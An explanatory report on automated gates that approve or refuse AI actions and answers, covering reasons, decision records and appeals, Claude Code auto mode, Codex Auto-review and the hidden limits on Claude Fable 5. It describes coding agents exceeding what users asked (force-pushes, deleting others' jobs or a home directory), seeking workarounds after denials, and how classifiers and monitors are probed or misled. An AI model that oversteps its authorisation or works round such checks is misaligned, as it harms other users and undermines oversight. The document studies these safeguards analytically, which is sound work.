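# Reasons, records and appeals when AI outputs are approved or refused automatically

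## What reasons, records and appeals are for

Many AI systems now have gates, which are automated checks that approve or refuse an output, an action or a request before it takes effect. A company may run one on a chatbot's answer before the user sees it, on a command that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating other software) is about to execute, or on a request for access to a powerful model. Companies use gates largely to increase throughput, the number of decisions they can get in a given time at a given cost. For example, the AI developer Anthropic made a gate the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions from August 14, 2026. Before that, users approved each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the gate lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones while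 the agent looks for another way to do the task.

A gate can refuse a harmless output, action or request (a false positive) or approve a harmful one (a false negative). To correct either error, somebody has to notice it, show that it is an error, and find a person or office with the power to act. Reasons, records and appeals help people do this, but all three have drawbacks. Reasons take time and computing to write, and records take storage and may hold private material. An attacker can also use a detailed account of a refusal to work out how to word the next attempt.

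### A refused answer and an approved action

Suppose a network administrator asks a chatbot how a newly published flaw in her mail server works, because she has to decide whether to take the server offline tonight. She gets a one-line notice that the system cannot help. She can hardly object, since she does not know whether a gate stopped the answer or the service failed. If the notice included a reason code, a fixed category label such as "cyber", she would know that a gate stopped it and roughly which rule applied. If it included a rationale, free text written for the one decision, she might learn that the gate had classed her question as a request for help with an attack. She could dispute that, because she runs the server and was asking about defence, but she would still need somewhere to send the complaint.

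Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of a wrong approval from the company's own tests. The user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed code changes awaiting review. The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of the work with the agent's version and can permanently erase history. The gate correctly identified the danger but approved the action because it treated the user's instruction as consent.

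The overwritten history might have held a colleague's unfinished work. That colleague would have made no request, received no notice and might not know that a gate exists. A week later, they would just find some code missing. A reason sent to the user at the time would not have helped the colleague. They would need a decision record, the stored data from which a later reviewer can reconstruct and judge a decision. In this case, the record would include at least the instruction, the exact command, the verdict, the rules in force that day and any grounds the gate produced.

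### Four purposes of a reason

People who are refused something often want to know what to do differently. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, give the example of a rejected law-school applicant, who may want a review but more likely wants to know what to change before applying again. To help with that, the reason given has to be the true one. They imagine two navy pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but says the gap between the aircraft had grown too wide. Either would have been a good reason to slow down, but the pilot behind, relying on the wrong one, may not slow down at the next bank of cloud, and the two may crash.

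Babic and Cohen are arguing here against the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who holds that a bank refusing a loan need only give a legitimate ground that fits the facts, even if nobody knows which ground led the bank's model to refuse. Such a ground may well be enough to show that the refusal was permissible, but it is a poor basis for planning. If the notice cites the word "exploit" and the gate in fact reacted to something else, the administrator will waste her evening rewording the question.

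Having to give reasons also affects the person who writes them. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the usual expectation that writing reasons, and being accountable for the written text, will make judges deliberate more and keep closer to the law. Judges may still write their reasons to fit a decision they have already made, but Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that the law never relied on deciders to report their thoughts accurately, and that it requires reasons because human minds are opaque and prone to bias and error. When American courts review a federal agency's regulation, they check whether the agency's record shows a reasoned choice backed by evidence. Agencies that expect this review have an incentive to choose rules they can defend on such a record.

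That kind of discipline depends on a decider who anticipates the review. When the gate is a model, the discipline has to work mostly through the company, whose staff can read the rationales and change the gate when they find bad ones. A rationale produced after the model's verdict cannot affect that verdict.

An appeal needs something other than advice for next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish such advice, which presumes that the decision was right, from a challenge, which presumes that it may have been wrong. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it more narrowly, as giving the person enough information to demand that the decider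 revoke the decision. They also point out that developers have to show that a model is reliable overall, but the person affected has to detect the error in a single decision.

European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) cites guidance from European regulators that people cannot contest a decision properly unless they understand it and know its legal basis. The administrator's best argument may be a fact the gate never had, such as proof that she manages the server. A reason is useful to her if it shows that this fact would matter.

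Some errors can be found only by comparing decisions. In another of Babic and Cohen's examples, a man's date turns him down, citing a rule against dating men under six feet. A month later he finds out that the same person is seriously seeing someone who is five feet eight. He could not have known from his own case alone that the reason was false. They also describe an imaginary judge who cites a lack of remorse when sentencing Black defendants but never when sentencing white ones. Each sentence looks justified on its own, and the discrimination is visible only when the sentences are compared.

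Strandburg says one function of reason-giving in government is to allow this outside scrutiny, so that citizens and other officials can evaluate and criticise decisions and seek reform. Such scrutiny requires records of many decisions in a comparable form. Reason codes tell the administrator little, but they work well here because a researcher can count them and see, for example, that "cyber" refusals doubled in a month or mostly affected questions in one language. Rationales are harder to count, but someone who reads enough of them can check whether similar cases were decided on similar grounds. Legal scholars say a process has reviewability when its records let an outsider assess both single decisions and the process as a whole.

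### Schauer's argument about commitment

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", that giving reasons would have a drawback even if they took no effort to write. His argument, restated in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (Schauer, 2009), starts from the observation that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain implies that he will carry one whenever the forecast is for rain. In 1957 the California Supreme Court rejected a claim over a boy who had suffocated under a sand pile. The court explained why sand piles in general are not "attractive nuisances", the legal term for hazards that draw children in, so its reasoning applied to every other sand pile too.

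Schauer argues that giving a reason creates a commitment because reasons are broad. It resembles making a promise, since other people rely on the reason and may fairly expect the giver to follow it in the next case it covers. The commitment is only presumptive, so the giver can still point to a relevant difference or a weightier consideration. But it extends to cases whose facts nobody can yet foresee. The broader a court's reason is, the more guidance it gives people and the less freedom the court has to decide later cases as it thinks best.

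Courts therefore give reasons for only some of their decisions. The US Supreme Court turns away thousands of cases every year without explaining why, and a trial judge who rules on an objection says only "sustained" or "overruled". Schauer writes that trials would come to a standstill if judges had to explain every such ruling, even aloud. *Within the Sound of Silence*, a law article prompted by the Supreme Court's growing use of unexplained orders, reports strong criticism of those orders but itself argues that reasons can conflict with other values in the legal process.

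Schauer's argument partly explains why a company that runs a gate might prefer short notices. The code "cyber" commits the company to almost nothing. If the notice had instead told the administrator that she was refused for asking how to exploit a published flaw, then on Schauer's account the company would have to refuse every student, journalist and defender who asked the same thing, or explain why it treated them differently.

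The comparison with courts fails in one respect, though. Judges' reasons constrain later decisions in practice because lawyers quote them in later hearings. A model usually writes each rationale without reference to earlier ones, and two people who receive contradictory rationales will rarely meet. The model's reasons constrain the company's later decisions only if somebody stores them, compares them and treats a contradiction as a fault.

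### One million decisions a day

The arithmetic below is illustrative. It assumes that a gate makes one million decisions a day, that each verdict takes one word and each code one more, and that a person reads 250 words a minute for eight hours.

| Output for each decision | Words a day | Reading time | Readers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 1 million | 67 hours | about 8 |
| Verdict and reason code | 2 million | 133 hours | about 17 |
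| 100-word rationale | 100 million | 6,667 hours | about 833 |

Language models can write 100 million words of rationales a day, though this uses computing power and delays actions if the gate has to finish each rationale before the action runs. Finding the 833 people needed to read them is harder. To check whether a rationale is correct, a reviewer also has to examine the case, which takes longer than reading the rationale. At this volume, most rationales will therefore go unread unless they become relevant to a dispute.

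A company could save most of the effort by explaining only its refusals. If the gate refuses 1% of a day's million cases, the 10,000 rationales total a million words, no more than the bare verdicts for all the cases. But this would leave 990,000 approvals a day unexplained. Reviewing a random sample of all decisions would cover approvals too, and 1,000 rationales take less than seven hours to read. However, sampling misses most rare errors. If 100 of the day's million decisions were wrong approvals, a daily sample of 1,000 would include one of them about every ten days.

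### Wrong approvals and missing complainants

Complaints do not fill that gap, because they come mostly from people whom a gate has refused. The administrator knows that she did not get her answer and has a motive to say so. The user who wanted a tidier pull request has no such motive, and the colleague, who does, has not noticed yet. A wrong approval often harms a stranger, such as the target of a scam message that a chatbot should not have written, and that person will never learn that a gate was involved.

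The same imbalance affects what a company can measure. Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' work to estimate how often its gate blocks harmless actions, but only 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The second set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label it. A single case changes the measured error rate by almost two percentage points in the set of 52, compared with a hundredth of a point in the set of 10,000. The 52 also came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

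Refusals can go unnoticed too. When the Claude Code gate blocks a command, the denial goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task, so the user may never hear of it. A mistaken refusal does little harm when the agent can retry, but a mistakenly approved deletion may be impossible to undo.

A company that tunes its gate by the complaints it receives will hear far more about false positives than false negatives, and will probably loosen the gate until some harm becomes public. One remedy is to let other people object. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found support for letting government bodies, lawyers and other groups contest a decision on an affected person's behalf. Several submitters also wanted class actions, arguing that an AI system is more likely to affect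 people as members of a group. Such challengers would need records of approvals as well as refusals, which the company has little reason to volunteer. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise argue that decision makers in general gain little by giving people evidence against their decisions.

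## Approving and denying the actions of coding agents: Claude Code and Codex

A coding agent works through tool calls, which are requests to run a command, change a file, fetch a web page or use another program. Originally, only the user could approve a call that might do damage in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Developers could face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, and many stopped reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%.

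A 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do refuse some requests. But many had found ways to avoid the permission prompts altogether. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

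*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal Codex users similarly allowed every command beginning with "python". In July 2026, after a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux (quoted in Willison, 2026) said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with neither a sandbox (a restricted area in which the agent's commands run) nor automatic review. He explained that the model had tried to set up a temporary directory and deleted the user's home directory by mistake.

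### The path of an action through auto mode

Anthropic first offered auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check on the agent's actions, in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Most tool calls never reach the model that does the checking. Claude Code lets the agent use tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, and run particular commands that the user has allowed through narrow rules. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect those edits later with version control, software that keeps a history of changes. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one allowing any Python command, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from the check.

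Everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that judges each action before it runs. This includes most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. In March the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*.

The classifier quickly checks each action it receives, then checks the flagged ones again more slowly, with reasoning. In the first stage, it writes a single token (a word or part of a word), "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it writes "no", the action runs. If it writes "yes", the same model receives the same prompt again, except that the final instruction now asks it to reason carefully before giving a verdict. Because the rest of the prompt is unchanged, the system can reuse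 almost all of the computation from the first stage, and the additional computation is mostly for the reasoning.

The prompt directs the classifier to judge what an action would really do. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier must evaluate the script's contents. It checks the action against a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In an example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block that deletion because the job might have belonged to somebody else.

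### Why the classifier does not read the agent's explanations

Agents usually explain in a sentence or two what they are doing and why. Auto mode removes those explanations before the classifier sees the session, because Anthropic did not want an agent's persuasive justification to lead the classifier to a bad decision. An agent trying to finish a task might claim, for example, that the user had already implicitly approved a deletion. Auto mode also removes tool output, because hostile instructions usually enter a session through files and web pages. The classifier sees only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands.

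Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs on its 52 real cases of overstepping. The classifier performed worse when it also received the agent's messages and the tool outputs. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

If the user never mentioned job "abc123", the classifier cannot tell without this material whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it. A rule from later in 2026 addresses a similar gap: the classifier blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder when the command refers to the folder only by a variable whose value came from earlier output. The classifier lifts the block if the user names the exact path or the agent tries the command again with the path written out.

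Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. These facts come from software, so the classifier does not have to rely on the agent's claims about them. The agent still cannot argue for its own action, and only the user's words can show that an action was authorised.

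### Error rates and the number of written reasons

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on the 10,000 ordinary calls, the 52 cases of overstepping, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| | Ordinary calls blocked (10,000) | Overstepping missed (52) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

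The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives. It also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, so the share of overstepping actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which got through, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" and says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

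These rates also determine how much reasoning the system writes. Of 10,000 harmless actions that reach the classifier, the first stage flags about 850. The second stage writes reasoning for each of those, then approves about 810 and blocks 40. The other 9,150 run with no written reasoning. If the reasoning averaged 100 words per action, a person could read it all at 250 words a minute in just under six hours, compared with 67 hours if the classifier had reasoned about every action.

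How often a block is correct depends on how common harmful actions are. The next table assumes that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that the March rates apply.

| Outcome of 10,000 checks | Harmless actions | Harmful actions | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved at the first stage | 9,141 | 0.7 | No |
| Approved at the second stage | 809 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Blocked | 40 | 8.3 | Yes |

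On these assumptions, the gate blocks about 48 actions, of which 8.3 are harmful, so only 17% of blocks are correct. The gate wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, but there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one. If one action in 100 were harmful, 68% of blocks would be correct, compared with only 2% if one in 10,000 were. The uncertainty about the 52 cases matters much less, because the share of correct blocks stays between 15% and 19% for any miss rate between 9% and 30%.

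A user who sees a denial therefore has good grounds to suspect a mistake, and a stated reason could help identify the one denial in six that is correct. Wrong approvals are much harder to find, because only about one approved action in 5,900 is harmful. Among actions approved at the second stage, the rate is about one in 780, so an auditor with limited time would do better to start there.

The second stage also writes down its reasoning, which can show what went wrong when it approves a dangerous action. Anthropic used this reasoning to find that, in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, as with the force-push described earlier. The written reasoning may not give the real cause of a verdict. When the first stage lets a dangerous action through, the only record is the word "no".

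It is hard to tell from block rates alone whether a gate is working. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checks of harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, if the errors are independent.

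### How well people do the same job

Auto mode replaced a person clicking "approve", so Anthropic also tested how well people do that job. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who thought they were joining a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, and partway through each session the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

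The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, the testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and both allowed 110. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

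The comparison has several limits. The testers were paid participants with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them less careful than a developer working on a real project. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the hardest cases for auto mode combine plain danger with doubtful consent. People may do better on those cases because they know what they meant by their own instructions, and employees had themselves refused some of the 52 real cases.

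Even so, tester boredom alone can't explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, and the decline over a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue. The study is strong evidence that auto mode is better than habitual clicking, but it does not compare auto mode with an attentive reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which serve real customers.

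A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode. Those who followed Anthropic's advice to keep manual approval for production work would have had more opportunity for serious harm in their sessions.

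### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released its own gate, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in approved folders and run local commands, but cannot use the network. It must request approval to do anything outside those limits. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three, or 240 times as often. The proportions vary with the kind of work and how the sandbox is set up.

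In Codex, the sandbox does much of the sorting that the one-token stage does in Claude Code. A model reasons about every request that crosses the sandbox boundary and, according to OpenAI's current documentation, *Auto-review*, returns a rationale with its decision. In the snapshot, that would mean 720 rationales for 10,000 actions. Nobody judges the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox individually, so if one of them does damage, there will be no decision to examine. The sandbox limits how far the damage can spread, but the agent can still ruin files it has permission to edit.

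The Codex reviewer also receives more of the session than Anthropic's classifier does, including tool outputs and the messages the agent has shown to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill in missing facts, though it rarely does. It can therefore often determine where a job number or file path came from, but it also reads text that the agent or an outsider may have written to influence it. Leaving that text out worked better in Anthropic's tests, but those tests used Anthropic's own model and prompt, so the result may not carry over to OpenAI's.

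The companies' error rates are hard to compare. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behaviour, whereas Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real ones. They also report that it approved 99.1% of real, user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. This is a reasonable measure of how seldom Auto-review gets in the way, but a poor measure of its accuracy, because some of those users will have approved requests out of habit, and a denial may have been right when the user was wrong.

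Codex users have to opt in to the gate. OpenAI's documentation for its desktop app, *权限* ("Permissions"), suggests asking the user for approval in most tasks, and Auto-review appears in the menu only after the user enables it in the settings. But many Claude Code users now have a gate they never chose, so a clear notice of what it blocked matters more to them.

### What happens after a denial

When the Codex reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the rationale and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues say the rationale gives the agent enough information to continue safely, and that in OpenAI's internal use the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. There was no comparison group of agents that received a refusal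 without a rationale, so this figure does not show how much the rationale contributes.

In March, Claude Code also returned denials to the agent with a reason. According to Anthropic's release notes, version 2.1.193 began showing the reasons to users as well, in the session transcript, the notification and the list of recent denials. Since version 2.1.208, however, the reason in most sessions has been the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written explanation. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.208* (2026) dates that version to July 13, 2026, and records a correction to the wording of denials. Denials had previously read as though the user did not want to proceed, and now state that permission was denied.

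Some notices still carry a reason code. Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode shows denials labelled with the name of the rule that the classifier matched, such as "Data Exfiltration" or "Production Deploy", and users can print the full text of that rule. The label helps users who want to change the settings find the right rule, but it does not explain why the classifier matched that rule. A notice that says only "Blocked by classifier" gives neither the rule nor the explanation, although the user can still look up the exact command.

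Both systems limit how many denials an agent can receive, which stops it from trying variations of an action until one is approved. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and auto mode resumes when the user approves the action.

They also alert a person to some false positives. Mistaken blocks cluster, because a classifier that has not been told that a storage site belongs to the user's company will probably block every upload to it. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks this kind of information, which the user or an administrator can add to the settings. If mistaken blocks instead fell at random on 0.4% of harmless actions, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three.

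In an unattended run, Claude Code has nobody to ask. In March, it ended the run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working without the blocked action, so a few false positives do not make a long job fail. But the job's owner loses the obvious warning of a stopped run, which prompts somebody to find out why, and may not notice that a step was skipped.

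A gate can also fail to reach a verdict, for example because the classifier's reply is unreadable. Claude Code then denies the action without a notification and leaves it out of the list of recent denials, although the conversation includes a line saying that the check had no usable answer. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials, with a message to the agent that a timeout does not prove the action is dangerous. Without this distinction, a user who wants to object may spend time defending an action that the gate never judged unsafe.

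### Overriding a denial

A Codex user who disagrees with a denial can type "/approve", choose the action from a list of recent denials and authorise one retry of that exact action in the same context. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, but the reviewer can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Claude Code users can mark a recently denied action for a retry with manual approval, or state in their next message that they want it. Under a "soft" rule, a message is enough if it describes the exact action, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" does not. "Hard" rules, which by default cover sending private data to outsiders, block the action in auto mode whatever the user says, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

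In both products, a successful challenge usually adds information about what the user wants. This works well in the most common dispute, where the user did intend the action. It works less well when the action affects other people, because neither procedure requires their consent. For example, a user can authorise a force-push to a shared branch without the agreement of the colleague whose work it overwrites.

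### Who receives the reason and what the logs hold

The two systems now differ most in the reasons they give.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a denial | The agent and the user get a rule name or "Blocked by classifier" | The agent gets a written rationale |
| Who can contest it | The user, except under hard rules | The user, for one retry that the reviewer checks again |
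| Who can change the rules | Users and administrators; a user's exception can override an organisation's soft rule | Users and administrators; the organisation's policy takes precedence |
| Stored on the user's machine | Session transcript | Session transcripts, including those of reviews |
| Easy to look up | Recently denied actions | Up to ten recent denials in each conversation |

Organisations can export activity from both Claude Code and Codex through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs to monitoring software. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists an event for each tool decision in Codex, with the tool's name, whether the call was approved, denied or aborted, and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. Anthropic's documentation for Cowork, an agent in its desktop app that uses the same kind of check, lists fields for the permission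 mode, the classifier's verdict, the category and a request identifier. The category is a reason code, so an organisation can count denials by rule. An organisation can also add a small program, called a hook, to capture the exact input of every denied action in Claude Code.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's security staff use such logs. Ordinary security software can report that a process started or a file changed, but not what the user had asked for. When this software raises an alert about Codex, a separate AI agent reads the original request, the tool calls, the approval decisions, the results and any network blocks. The security team then uses the agent's analysis to decide whether the event was expected behaviour, an honest mistake or something that needs further action.

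That method depends on having the user's words, which the exported logs may leave out. Codex redacts prompts by default, according to Vaughan, although OpenAI's published configuration includes them. Claude Code leaves the text of the model's responses out of the export unless the organisation asks for it. These defaults protect private material, but they remove the evidence needed to judge the most common type of wrong approval. Without the words "Clean up the PR", a reviewer can see that the gate approved a force-push but cannot tell whether the user had agreed to one.

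The local transcript may still contain those words. Since version 2.1.205, the classifier has blocked the agent's attempts to write to Claude Code's session transcripts, so an agent should not be able to alter the record of its own actions. But the transcript is on the computer of the person who ran the agent. The colleague who lost work would have to persuade that person to share it, or ask an administrator, who could help only if they had turned on the export, with prompts included, before the force-push.

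## Claude Fable 5: from undisclosed limits to refusals with a stated category

A gate on a chatbot's answers can be much harder to notice than a gate on a coding agent's commands. Anyone who checks can see that a blocked command did not run, but a company can let a chatbot reply and make the reply worse. Anthropic did this with one type of request when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. After heavy criticism, it announced the next day that it would stop.

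### The launch and the hidden limits

Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers to block the riskiest requests.

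Users saw a notice when a classifier flagged a request on one of three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answered instead. Passing a refused request to another, usually less capable, model is called a fallback. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, according to Anthropic's launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

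Anthropic also restricted a fourth subject, the development of frontier AI models, which the launch post did not mention. The restriction appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reprints that section. Anthropic wrote that it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. It would therefore limit Fable 5's help with work such as building the software for large training runs or designing AI chips.

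The card states that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity with "steering vectors" or adding a small set of specially trained parameters. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

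Those organisations could have noticed a large effect. If they sent an average amount of traffic and all the affected requests came from them, Anthropic would have limited at least 30% of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because AI developers tend to be heavy users.

### The objections and the reversal

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the model would also hold back people developing AI for work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

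Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, wrote in Interconnects that the visible filters were frustrating but Anthropic was entitled to use them. He called the hidden limits the damaging part. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that the line between frontier development and other AI research is blurred. AI safety researchers could not tell whether their projects would trigger the limits, and some hesitated to use the model at all.

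Anthropic apologised on June 10 for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests about frontier development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using its API, the interface for other software, would receive a reason, but Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended the restriction partly by citing its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing systems, and partly on national security grounds.

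### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation to developers. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, so it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

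This argument is serious because an attacker facing a visible safeguard can send a request, see whether the system flags it, change the wording and try again. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a method that automates this search and has found ways around earlier Anthropic classifiers. To withstand such a search, a company has to set the blocking line well short of the dangerous requests, so that someone who gets slightly past it still gains little. Harmless requests in that gap become false positives. If attackers cannot see where the line is, the company can draw it much closer to the requests it wants to stop.

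Hidden limits are harder for an attacker to detect than visible safeguards. With a visible safeguard, an attacker can learn from one request whether a given wording triggers it. Suppose instead that the model normally solves a certain kind of programming task 60% of the time, and a hidden limit cuts this to 50%. By a rough calculation, an attacker would need about 150 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The attacker would also have to know the normal success rate, which few outsiders could have measured on a model released that week.

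The same calculation applies to honest users, but they are in a worse position. A rival laboratory can pay for 150 attempts, while a student whose training code runs slowly asks once or twice and cannot tell whether the task is hard, the model made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic held the model back. She may spend a week looking for the fault in her own design. She cannot object to the restriction because she does not know that a gate was applied to her request.

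The low overall rate of limited requests would not have helped the student much in judging whether a limit had caused a poor answer. If every limited answer is poor, and 5% of ordinary answers are too, limits would account for only about one poor answer in 170 across all traffic, but nine in ten in an organisation where Anthropic limited 30% of requests. She had no way to find out which figure was closer to her own case.

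Outsiders also could not check the claim that false positives were very rare. The 0.03% estimate covers all affected requests, whether or not they concerned frontier development. If requests that did concern it were even rarer, most of the affected ones could have been mistakes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that user complaints had made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise, and that hidden limits would end those complaints. A narrow, hidden safeguard may therefore make fewer errors at first but take longer to correct.

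One question in the same essay is why Anthropic did not also hide its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, if hiding them works better. One possible answer is that a hidden failure can do more harm in those fields. A defender who asks for a security check and receives a deliberately shallow one may conclude from the clean result that the server is safe.

Events after the reversal partly support Anthropic. The company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A commenter on the essay reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter said that the answer was good and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

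By September, though, Anthropic counted frontier development among the categories with the fewest false positives. If that measurement is right, it took about three months to make a visible safeguard reasonably precise. In that case, the main argument for hiding the limits was that it let Anthropic release the model in June, before a precise visible safeguard was ready.

### The refusal message from 2025 to 2026

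In September 2025, when a classifier stopped a Claude model's answer, the developer's software received the word "refusal" and no explanation. Anthropic told developers to write their own message for users, but the developers didn't know the reason for the refusal either. They also had to remove or change the refused turn, or the model would keep refusing.

The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for developers, added a reason code and a one-sentence explanation to refusals, and listed four categories. The November version added a fifth, "general_harms", and introduced charges for some refusals that were free in June.

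| Category | What the request might involve | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
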